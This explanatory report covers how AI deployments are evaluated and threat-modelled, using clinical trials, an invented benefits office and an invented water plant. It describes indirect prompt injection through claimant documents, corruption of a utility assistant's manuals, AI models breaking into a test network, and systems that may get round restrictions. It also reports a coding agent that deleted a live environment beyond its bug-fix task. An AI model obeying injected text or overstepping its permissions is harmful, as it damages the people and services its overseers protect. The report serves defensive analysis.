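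Doctors have long known the value of asking patients questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic outpatient study in which the referral letter and the history were enough for the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. Breda and colleagues scored the program's list, but only 1,228 of the Fitbit users reported a clinician's diagnosis to compare it with. The Oxford team instead scored what the person concluded, which matters because a user can ignore a good list.

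Penda's trial tested professionals on ordinary shifts. From January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult, and Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it, or about one fewer treatment error per 14 visits.

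During the first month, the fall in treatment errors was only about 4 per cent, small enough to be due to chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The engineers had also been fixing the software, so the later improvement can't be credited to coaching alone. Still, a trial that stopped after four weeks would have given a poor idea of how these clinicians would use the tool by the tenth week.

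The error figures need some caution. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and the raters saw only the notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model ran the tool, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoids the reliance on notes. At two Nigerian clinics, physicians who treated the same patients compared the health workers' plans with and without a model's help, without knowing which plans had the model's help.

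Among Penda's patients, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool said eight days later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 per cent of patients did not answer. A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and used treatment failure within 14 days as its main measure. ReachMD reports that treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it, which was also not a significant difference, although clinicians' decisions improved. With roughly a hundred failures in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. But the result does rule out the assumption that 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors means 16 per cent fewer patients who stay ill.

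Trials also show how much time a tool takes. In the 2025 study the median visit lasted 13.0 minutes without AI Consult and 16.4 minutes with it. Penda handles about a thousand visits a day, so the difference would add up to about 57 hours of clinicians' time daily. Staff at a clinic with no spare time might make up the difference by clicking through the alerts without reading them properly.

### What is the human in the loop there to do?

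When Penda's trial began, clinicians who could see the alerts ended 35 to 40 per cent of visits with a red alert unresolved, even though every one of those visits had a "human in the loop". The rate was about the same among colleagues who could not see the alerts.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that people use this phrase to suggest safety without examining what the oversight involves. The phrase describes a user only as someone between the system and the outcome. It leaves out their training, their workload, what they can see and whether they can refuse.

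Analysts can ask what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) separates processes that produce a decision unless a person stops or changes it from those that produce no decision without a person. At Penda there is no prescription until a clinician writes one. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, ran software that accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, 44 per cent were still wrong, which is a poor result for a safeguard even though the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest.

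Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a person in the loop, four of which matter most here. One person may be there for several of these reasons. Crootof and colleagues state some of the requirements in this table, such as a corrector's power to change the result, and the others follow from the purpose of each role.

| Role | Skill | Time | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting errors | Able to judge the case without the system's answer | Enough to look at the evidence | To change or reject the result |
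| Taking responsibility | Judgement, and knowledge of how the system can fail | Enough to reach a decision of one's own | The final say |
| Slowing the process | Enough to know what one is approving | The delay is the purpose, so nobody may penalise it | To hold a case back |
| Merely being present | None | None | None |

An analyst can check the first row with simple division. If a benefits officer has to review 200 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, each claim gets 2.4 minutes. If reading a file takes ten minutes, the officer isn't correcting errors, even if that is part of the job description. The officer may still slow the process down, which can be useful, and will probably take the blame for errors.

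Organisations often hold people responsible for failures without giving them the means to prevent them. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control by mistake. The US Navy charged him with homicide. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs responsibility for events they had no real power to affect.

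Even a person with skill, time and authority may not use them. *Metis AI* (2026) cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation even when it is wrong. This is also a worry with the Maven targeting software at US Central Command. But people can also ignore a system that is right, as Penda's clinicians did at first. After the fixes and the coaching, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the others. An analyst has to test for both errors, by planting some wrong recommendations among the right ones in a trial and counting how many of each the users accept.

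### Prompts as practitioners write them

Users also shape a system's output by what they leave out. In *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*, Whelan and Frant (2026) tested three leading models on 13 conflict scenarios, each written at three levels of detail. They scored whether the answers applied the Women, Peace and Security agenda, a set of commitments based on a UN Security Council resolution that asks governments to consider women, protect civilians and involve affected communities. The average score was 0.65 out of 1 when the prompts named groups such as displaced women or female ex-combatants, and 0.08 when the prompts were written like terse field reports. A separate score for recommending contact with affected communities fell from 0.71 to 0.22.

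Whelan and Frant are fellows of Our Secure Future, an organisation that campaigns for this agenda, and they want defence ministries to write their benchmark into contracts. They also used their own scoring rubric, and the article does not explain who scored the 13 scenarios. The AI judges and expert review it describes were for a different test, of four configurations of one model. Part of the fall comes from the design, because a model that just discusses the people named in a prompt will mention women when the prompt does. No officers took part, so the scores are not evidence that anyone would have made a worse decision.

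Other work offers some support. *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025) had two five-person teams score six models on three real conflicts, and found that the models gave advice without making the basic enquiries a human mediator would make. That study also comes from an organisation judging by its own criteria. Research on medical triage suggests caution about the exact numbers. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested 11 model configurations in six question formats and found that the failure rate reported by an earlier study varied across them.

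The fall from 0.65 to 0.08 is therefore weak evidence about military decisions, but good evidence that tidy test prompts can overstate how well a model performs. An analyst can avoid this with little effort by collecting a few dozen real reports or notes from future users, removing the names, and testing the system on those. Any weakness this reveals may be just as easy to fix. In the test of four configurations, giving the model detailed instructions raised its grade from between C– and D to a B, with no extra work for the user.

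### Records of real conversations

A developer whose model is already in use has millions of real prompts, but reading them would invade users' privacy. Anthropic's Clio system lets analysts work from summaries without opening the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) outlines how it works. A language model extracts one feature from each conversation, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to omit personal details. Software groups similar requests and discards groups that are too small, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A model then summarises each remaining group, and another pass grades the summary from 1 to 5 for privacy.

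*Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could still leak if several safeguards fail together, and that totals can reveal something sensitive about a community even when they identify no individual.

A developer can use usage records to correct its assumptions about how people use its product. Breda and colleagues cite an analysis of one chat platform which found that more than a quarter of conversations seeking personal guidance were about health and wellness. They also cite a finding that close to 20 per cent of health conversations involve assessing symptoms or discussing a condition. A developer that sees such figures knows that the Oxford team's volunteers resemble a large group of its real users, even if it never sold the product as medical.

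The records help much less with a particular high-stakes use. The rule that protects privacy also hides rare uses, so a clinic with 30 conversations a month could disappear from the summaries. A conversation shows what somebody typed, but often not their job, and seldom what they did next. Diaries can provide this information on a small scale. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients handed in their transcripts and also answered questions about why they had asked, what their doctor said and how the doctor's advice differed from the AI's.

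Before a first deployment there are no conversations to analyse. A developer can look at records from an earlier product, but people who chose to use a public chatbot at home may write very differently from nurses whose hospital has given them a triage tool. Penda's "shadow mode" is a partial substitute. The software runs on real visits and logs the alerts it would have given, but clinicians don't see them. This shows how the model handles hurried notes and how often it would interrupt, but not how clinicians would respond to the alerts.

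Shadow mode can also hide a useful warning from clinicians. During the 2025 trial, Penda ran AI Consult in shadow mode for the clinicians who weren't given the tool. One of them treated a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who died. AI Consult had logged several red alerts that called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them.

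## How do analysts identify attackers and misusers?

The nurses and clinicians in those trials wanted the software to work, but analysts also have to consider hostile people, whom they cannot observe directly. Security engineers therefore build a threat model, a structured account of what an organisation has to protect, from whom, and how somebody could attack or misuse the system. They draw a diagram of the system, list what is valuable in it and who the adversaries are, with their aims and means, then look for routes of attack, rank them and assign defences.

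An invented benefits office can serve as the example. Claimants send it about 3,000 files a day, mostly payslips, tenancy agreements and medical letters. The office wants a document assistant, built on a rented language model, that summarises each file for a caseworker and lists any missing evidence. The caseworker decides the claim. People could cause harm through this assistant in three quite different ways:

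- **An attack on the system.** A claimant sends in a document designed to make the assistant leave something out of its summary.
- **Misuse of the system against somebody else.** An employee asks the assistant where a former partner now lives, and it answers correctly.
- **Accidental misuse.** A caseworker sees "no evidence missing" and takes it to mean that the documents are genuine, which the assistant never checked.

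Each of these threats needs its own defence. A filter for hostile documents won't stop the employee, who has a valid login, or prevent the caseworker's mistake. Microsoft's guidance for teams building AI applications, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, includes accidental misuse in the threat model. The caseworker's mistake is what Microsoft calls unintended use, which includes assuming that a safeguard exists when it doesn't.

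### Drawing the system

The path of a file through the office looks like this:

claimant → upload page → document store → assistant → caseworker → payment system

The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that the office trusts to different degrees. One is at the upload page, where anyone can send anything. Another is between the office and the company that hosts the model, and a third is around the payment system.

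A language model adds a boundary that is easy to miss. Ordinary software treats a letter as data, but a language model receives its instructions and the letter as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the letter as a command. Security engineers call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in a file or web page instead of coming from the user. The claimant's words therefore cross a boundary inside the assistant when the software puts them next to the office's instructions. Microsoft wants teams to treat that step as a separate security boundary.

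Microsoft also advises teams to draw the system as it actually runs, because design documents tend to simplify it. For example, an engineer may have let the assistant remember earlier files from the same household to save time. One person's document could then affect the summary of another person's claim, and an analyst working from the original design would miss this route.

### What to protect, and from whom

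Microsoft identifies assets before it considers attacks. The office's list would include claimants' records, correct payments and a service that stays up. It should also include less tangible assets, such as the caseworkers' well-founded trust in the summaries, because Microsoft finds that teams often protect these too little. Analysts should also write down at this stage what the assistant must never do, which in this office means changing bank details or refusing a claim.

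The adversaries might be these:

| Adversary | Aim | What they start with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimant hiding income | A higher payment | The right to submit files |
| Organised fraud group | Many payments under false names | Stolen documents, and time to learn what gets through |
| Criminal extortionists | A ransom, or records to sell | Any weakness in a service open to the internet |
| Employee with a private motive | One person's address or file | A valid login |
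| Foreign state | Disruption, or information about particular people | Skilled staff and patience |

On 26 November 2026, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which took its online welfare and pension services down as a precaution while payments continued. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the prime minister told a parliamentary committee the attack was AI-enabled, whereas Downing Street would say only that its speed and nature suggested so. Officials had found no evidence that anyone took personal data. The published account doesn't mention a document assistant. An office that spends all its effort on a new assistant could easily neglect the web pages that people use to reach it.

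### STRIDE and ATLAS

To find routes of attack, analysts go round the diagram with a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999 for ordinary software. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat, and each becomes a question about the office:

| Threat | Question for the benefits office |
| --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Can somebody submit files in another claimant's name? |
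| Tampering | Can a document alter the assistant's instructions or another person's summary? |
| Repudiation | If somebody denies an action, can the office show who did what, and with which version of the model? |
| Information disclosure | Can a summary reveal details from another household's file? |
| Denial of service | Can a flood of files stop the assistant in the week before payments are due? |
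| Elevation of privilege | Can text in a file make the assistant use a tool that the claimant has no right to use? |

Analysts can use STRIDE without any special knowledge of AI, but without that knowledge they may miss attacks specific to AI. An analyst asking about tampering, for example, may think only of the upload page. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists techniques that attackers or researchers have used against AI systems, arranged by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage. An analyst who looks up tampering there will learn that someone can corrupt a model through its training data, long before the office rents it.

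Neither tool helps analysts identify the hurried caseworker, because that person isn't attacking anything. Analysts are more likely to do so by using Microsoft's questions about accidental misuse or by spending a day watching caseworkers.

### Ranking threats and assigning defences

The hospital in the triage example rated its hazards by combining probability and severity. Microsoft argues against multiplying the two for systems that operate on a massive scale, because behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. It recommends prioritising threats by severity and using likelihood to choose the kind of response. People can review rare, severe cases by hand, while frequent failures need automatic controls.

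The scale argument is weaker for a single office. At 3,000 files a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once every 333 working days. Multiplication would also work well enough for the global service if the analyst counted failures per year instead of per interaction.

Analysts have reason to distrust likelihoods in a threat model because attackers choose their inputs. A weakness that only one ordinary file in a million would trigger may be triggered by every file from a fraud group that has discovered it. The past rate is little help in predicting what will happen after the discovery.

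With severity first, the office's ranking could begin like this:

| Threat | Severity | Likelihood | Main defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee finds a former partner's address | Very high, since it could lead to violence | Rare | The assistant opens only files assigned to that caseworker, and a manager reviews every exception |
| Summary includes another household's details | High | Rare | No memory shared between cases |
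| Document steers its own summary | Moderate for one claim, high if a group repeats it | Unknown | The software marks claimants' text as untrusted, and the assistant has no tool that changes a record |
| Caseworker treats a summary as proof | Moderate | Daily | The screen states what the assistant did not check and links each point to the page it came from |

These defences reflect Microsoft's advice to assume that the model will sometimes misinterpret its input and to limit the damage when it does. For example, if the assistant has no ability to alter bank details, a malicious document cannot cause it to alter them. The office also needs logs that link each summary to the files and instructions behind it, so that it can tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

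### The harm that a threat model misses

Suppose the office adds a filter that sets suspicious files aside for a specialist. Three of the day's 3,000 files are hostile. The filter catches 90 per cent of hostile files and wrongly stops 2 per cent of honest ones:

hostile files stopped: 3 × 0.9 = 2.7

honest files stopped: 2,997 × 0.02 ≈ 60

About 96 per cent of the stopped files therefore come from honest people. A disproportionate share of these people may well photograph documents with an old phone or have letters in another language, and they could wait weeks for money they need for rent. In the threat model, the filter still counts as a defence that works nine times out of ten.

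This case shows why Khlaaf's objection to using security methods for safety questions matters in practice. The filter is working as designed and nobody has attacked it, so a security method would record no threat.

Khlaaf also objects to scoring schemes such as DREAD, which researchers have proposed for ranking the harms of AI. DREAD rates a threat by its damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Two competent assessors could disagree widely about discoverability. One may think a way of steering summaries is obscure, while the other expects to see it on a forum within a week. Khlaaf cites literature that finds such scores subjective, and adds that DREAD and the widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System rate individual vulnerabilities and do not model threats to the design as a whole.

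The complaint about subjectivity is fair, but it applies equally to safety ratings such as the one Khlaaf gives the skin cancer hazard. The objection about scope is much stronger, because even with more careful scoring, the analysis would still leave out the 60 honest claimants.

The best reply is Khlaaf's own proposal to make threat modelling part of a wider safety assessment. For the benefits office, the hazard might be that a caseworker decides a claim using a summary that omits an important fact. A hostile document, a faint scan or a model error can cause this. Requiring caseworkers to open the original before they reduce or refuse a payment helps protect against all three. Analysts can also list the filter's false alarms as a new hazard in the same table and weigh them against the fraud the filter prevents.

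Security agencies have moved some way towards this view. In 2026, American, British and other allied agencies recommended "system-theoretic approaches" in guidance on AI agents (systems that take actions on their own), according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. One such approach is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which analysts use to look for unsafe actions whether or not an attacker caused them. Microsoft's guidance also goes further than the classic security method that Khlaaf criticises, by covering bias and overreliance. But a team following it would find the delayed claimants only if someone thought to list them.

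### Official guidance for deployers

The US National Security Agency wrote the agent guidance's predecessor, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), with two other American agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The document tells deployers to require a threat model from the system's primary developer and use it to plan their own defences. It also tells them to document the threats and potential impacts that apply to them, and to work out where the AI system sits within the security boundaries of their existing network.

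The developer's threat model is useful to the benefits office, which cannot see how someone might have corrupted the training data. But the developer does not know about the employee's former partner. The two parties have to combine their lists of possible attackers and misusers, and a contract that only requires the developer to hand over a document may not make them do so.

Most of the agencies' other advice is good security practice applied to AI. They advise organisations to inspect an imported model in an isolated area before using it, check the inputs, keep logs, hire outsiders to try to break in, and run a full evaluation before switching to a new version of the model. They also advise organisations to assume that a breach is inevitable or has already happened.

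The guidance from NSA and its partners is for organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. It excludes organisations that use a system somebody else has deployed. A benefits office that subscribes to a ready-made assistant on the vendor's servers would therefore fall outside its scope, even though it has the same claimants and employees as an office that hosts its own.

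Allied agencies followed this with advice on securing AI data and, in 2025, on AI in systems that control industrial equipment, as Edwards (2026) notes in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*. The guidance on agents came out on 1 May 2026. It has 30 pages and more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. It sorts the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design or configuration, unexpected behaviour, structural risks and unclear accountability.

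Its central advice is to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Biometric Update summarises the ideal as using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that writes to claimants and updates their records, so a benefits office would need a good reason to deploy one.

The US Department of Defense sets out a more formal procedure in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), which relies heavily on ATLAS. The guide's tables link threats to the phases of a system's life, from design to monitoring, and then to standard security controls. The system's owner "tailors" the controls by selecting those that fit the mission and documenting any departure from the baseline. After seeing this evidence and any unresolved weaknesses, a senior official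 decides whether the system may operate.

The guide also reproduces the gap that Khlaaf describes. It leaves expectations for how well an AI system performs to a separate toolkit. DoD tells authorising officials to consider performance figures but does not make them responsible for performance. A targeting aid could therefore be very secure and still mistake a farm vehicle for a launcher, and a different office would have to catch the error.

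### Clinic, utility and armed force

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, consider five classes of adversary: opportunists, people with inside help, criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and state-sponsored groups. All five can appear almost anywhere, but their order of importance changes with the setting. A plausible starting point is:

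| | Clinic | Utility | Armed force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main adversaries | Extortionists, and staff who misuse their access | State-sponsored groups and extortionists | Enemy forces and foreign intelligence services |
| Usual aim | Money, or one person's records | Disruption, now or in a later crisis | To learn what the system knows, or to mislead it at a chosen moment |
| Route to examine first | Ordinary weaknesses in office software | Suppliers, manuals and updates | The supply chain, captured equipment and false sensor data |
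| Likely misuse from inside | Looking up a neighbour | Asking an unapproved chatbot for help with a fault | Using a tool beyond its authorised task |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers state-sponsored groups highly likely to remain the greatest threat, as ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports. That judgement covers the whole country, but a small clinic would probably do better to worry first about extortion and its own staff. For a utility, criminals matter as well as states, because the NCSC also expects a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure to use AI-powered malware by 2028, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

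Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical indirect attack on an electricity transmission utility. The utility's operators use an assistant that consults engineering manuals, maintenance tickets and suppliers' notices. An adversary corrupts one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A tired operator accepts it, and the strain may spread to neighbouring systems. The adversary never touches the grid's controls, so an analyst who mapped only the control network would miss this route.

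An armed force faces opponents whose job is to study its systems and adapt to them, and its intelligence staff already analyse those opponents before an operation. DoD lists foreign intelligence collection, supply-chain exploitation and reverse engineering among the threats to its suppliers and systems. It also warns of adversaries who flood a system with chaff (junk data meant to influence its output) or send queries that increase the resources needed for monitoring. Increasing that burden on an armed force might gain an enemy an hour, whereas a criminal would seldom gain much from doing the same to a clinic.

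### Why assumptions about attackers age

The aims in the benefits office's table of adversaries will probably still be right in five years, but the column for what attackers start with may be out of date within a year. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), the NCSC similarly considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work at greater scale.

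*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that on 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agent software built for legitimate security testing, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools search exhaustively, adjust at once when an attempt fails, and cost little to run. The attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC added that the tools are noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

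Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in software flaws that vendors were finding, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that the November attacks mostly relied on leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected connections between programs. These are different from newly found software flaws, so the two statements are compatible. The same article cites a count of 10,848 services running ARTEX-like tools, though some of these may belong to legitimate testers.

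A test published on 1 December gives a better idea of how fast attackers' means are changing. The UK's AI Security Institute built a well-defended imitation of a company network and told OpenAI's models to gain administrative control of the network's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

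The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The NCSC thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, but it does not regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

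The benefits office therefore needs to revisit the table, which listed "skilled staff and patience" as the resources of a foreign state. A fraud group may soon be able to rent something similar. Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by four to six months, which would put abilities like Astra's in open models during 2027. DoD requires a review of security controls at least once a year, but an ability that only the leading laboratories' models had at one annual review could be available in freely downloadable models well before the next.

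## How are the networks, data and equipment around the system mapped?

The benefits office's threat model began with a diagram. To draw one, an analyst must first find out what the AI system is connected to. The analyst lists the data the system reads and how old that data is, the machines and software the system can reach, and the companies that supply them. The list should also include who maintains the equipment and what staff will do when part of it stops working.

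This section uses an invented water plant as its example, and all figures for it are illustrative. The plant takes water from a river, filters it and adds chlorine to kill germs. An operator sets the chlorine dose. The water company wants an AI adviser that reads the plant's sensors and recommends a dose every 15 minutes. The operator can accept or change each recommendation.

### The inventory

Computers and devices that control physical equipment are called operational technology. The main official guidance on adding AI to them is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies. It sorts equipment into layers, with sensors and pumps at the bottom, then local controllers, control-room screens, site-wide records and finally the office network at the top. Predictive models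 trained on plant data are typically used in the lower layers, while language models are typically used on the office network, sometimes with data copied from the plant.

For the water plant, an inventory might turn up the following:

| Item | What the analyst records | What turns up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data sources | Where each reading comes from, how old it is and who can change it | River sensors report every minute, but laboratory results are a day old |
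| Connected tools | What the AI system can read, change or start | The supplier's standard installation lets the adviser change the dose itself |
| Networks | Every route in and out, including remote access for repairs | A pump supplier installed a modem years ago, and it still works |
| Suppliers | Who hosts the model and who can update it | Updates arrive at night without notice |
| Fallback | What staff do without the AI system, and when they last practised | There is a printed table of doses, which new staff have never used |
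| Maintainers | Who cleans and repairs the equipment, and whom they tell | A contractor cleans the river sensors on Tuesdays and tells nobody |

The adviser's training data can be out of date even when the latest reading is a minute old. If the supplier trained the adviser on two dry years, its training data includes no floods. A change in the treatment process can also make the adviser less accurate over time, which engineers call drift.

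The data also needs protection. CISA warns that network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents stay valuable to an attacker for years, so the finished inventory is sensitive too. Measurements such as pressure and flow normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain them for much longer.

Some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A plant could therefore acquire an AI system just by replacing a broken controller. CISA advises operators to ask suppliers for a list of software components, the location of any hosted model, and the ability to switch AI features on and off. Suppliers should also tell customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice. A small water company may struggle to get these terms from a large supplier. Even a complete component list can establish where a model came from without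 showing that it behaves safely, as Thapa and colleagues point out.

Purchase records also miss tools that staff use without approval, such as a public chatbot that helps an engineer with a fault. Thapa and colleagues call these "shadow AI". The inventory should also record missing connections, which can matter as much as unwanted ones. An example is the unconnected intelligence databases behind the strike on Minab in Iran.

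### Affordances and permissions

Once analysts know what a system could access, they have to decide how much of that access it should have. Stix and colleagues' framework for this has three parts: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Access to a social media site, for example, is an affordance, and a system's permissions might let it read posts there but not publish them.

Their questions, slightly condensed, are these:

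| Part | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Deployment context | Is this use high-stakes, or would a particular affordance or permission make it so? Could a failure spread to connected systems? Do the remaining risks outweigh the benefits? |
| Affordances | Does the task require this one? What could the system do with it, and what harm could follow? Can permissions narrow it? |
| Permissions | Is this the minimum the task requires? How much human oversight does it remove, and is the benefit worth that? |

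For both affordances and permissions, they also ask whether the system could manipulate a poorly informed user into granting more.

Stix and colleagues apply the questions to an assistant that manages a user's email. They remove its internet access, because the assistant can answer emails without it. They also remove permission to delete messages, because archiving tidies an inbox just as well and the user can undo it. An assistant with access to the user's files could leak something confidential, so they suggest limiting it to one folder that the user fills, or requiring approval before it sends anything. It only needs to see which hours are free in the user's calendar.

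At the water plant, the first permission to remove is the adviser's ability to change the dose, since its job is to recommend one. The adviser needs weather forecasts but not internet access, because office staff can set up a computer to download the forecasts and pass them on every hour. CISA recommends sending plant readings out to the AI system instead of giving the system a permanent connection into the plant's network.

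Stix and colleagues concentrate on these outside factors because they think too little is known about a model's capabilities (what it can do under ideal conditions) and propensities (what it tends to do in practice). They found in 2025 that researchers disagreed about which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control, which smaller abilities each one requires, and at what level it becomes dangerous. Researchers did not agree, for example, on whether a model would have to be able to copy itself. The water company can refuse to give the adviser control of the pump even while these questions are unresolved.

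That is a good reason to start with affordances and permissions, but doing so doesn't remove all the uncertainty. To complete the framework's checklist, a company has to judge what behaviour each affordance would unlock "given the AI system capabilities". If it underestimates its model, it will list too few of the things the model could do with, say, a web browser. The email example also leaves out attackers who send malicious messages, so the company still needs a threat model.

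Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that restrictions make a system less useful, so there will be pressure to relax them, and that more advanced systems may get round them or persuade people to lift them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 14 interviews with experts, found that people also give up control unintentionally, checking an AI agent's work less carefully as it proves useful and gradually handing it more authority.

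Bollinger and colleagues also describe how a coding agent caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The agent had a routine bug to fix and chose to delete and rebuild the live environment as the most efficient solution. By their account, the agent had access that a bug fix does not normally require. Asking whether the task needed that access would have been enough to challenge it.

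A supplier's diagram may also be wrong about what a system can reach, so a deployer should check it on site. Before the water company's adviser goes live, engineers can use the computer it runs on to try to reach the pump controller, the internet and the office files. They should repeat the test after every update or repair, because a contractor may have opened a connection and forgotten to close it.

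### STPA at the water plant

Even without control of the pump, the adviser could give bad advice that the operator follows. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits this problem because it covers people and organisations as well as machines. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020) lists human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes of accidents that the method can help analysts anticipate. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out the four steps of STPA.

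**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The analyst first asks everyone with a stake in the plant what they most want to avoid. Two losses are enough here:

- L-1: People become ill.
- L-2: The town loses its water supply.

A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The plant has three:

- H-1: The plant sends out water with too little chlorine (L-1).
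- H-2: The plant sends out water with too much chlorine (L-1).
- H-3: The plant cannot produce enough treated water (L-2).

"The AI gives bad advice" does not belong in this list because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who started there might overlook others, such as an empty chlorine tank. A storm doesn't belong either, because the company can't control the weather.

The analyst reverses each hazard to get a constraint. For H-1, the plant must keep chlorine above a set minimum in all the water it sends out. The analyst also adds a constraint that if this fails, staff must detect the under-treated water and stop it before it reaches homes.

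Step 2 is the **control structure**, a diagram of who and what controls the process, with commands going down and information coming up. At the top, managers set the permitted range of doses and receive incident reports. Below them, the operator sets the dose and sees readings and alarms. The dosing controller, an ordinary industrial computer, then runs the pump that adds chlorine to the water. The adviser appears beside the operator, receiving readings and sending recommendations.

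Drawing the diagram shows that no line runs from the contractor who cleans the sensors to the control room, even though the contractor can change what the adviser reads.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** An action that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another, so the analyst has to state the circumstances. Lowering the dose is fine when the river is clear, for example, but dirty water needs more chlorine. The adviser cannot command the operator, but the analyst treats its recommendations as control actions because the operator accepts nearly all of them. The *STPA Handbook* gives four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

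| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not provided | The adviser does not recommend a higher dose when a storm has made the river dirty (H-1) | The adviser must recommend a higher dose when the river is dirty |
| Provided | The adviser recommends a lower dose while the river is dirty (H-1) | The adviser must not recommend a lower dose while the river is dirty |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The adviser recommends a higher dose after dirty water has passed the chlorine pump (H-1) | The adviser must recommend the higher dose before dirty water reaches the pump |
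| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The operator keeps a higher dose for hours after the river has cleared (H-2) | The operator must review a raised dose every 30 minutes |

The handbook describes these four types as provably complete, but somebody who knows the plant still has to supply the circumstances.

In step 4, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose that on the Tuesday after a storm, the contractor takes a sensor out of the river to clean it and leaves it in a bucket of clean water. The sensor correctly reports that the water is clear. The adviser recommends less chlorine, which would be right for clear water, and the operator sees a plausible reading and agrees.

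Nothing in this scenario has broken, so an analyst who looked only for faulty parts would miss it. The timestamp check that protected the triage assistant wouldn't help either, because the reading is only seconds old. The scenario leads to more specific constraints:

- The contractor must tell the control room before removing a sensor.
- The adviser must ignore any sensor under maintenance.
- The adviser must withhold its recommendation when two river sensors disagree.

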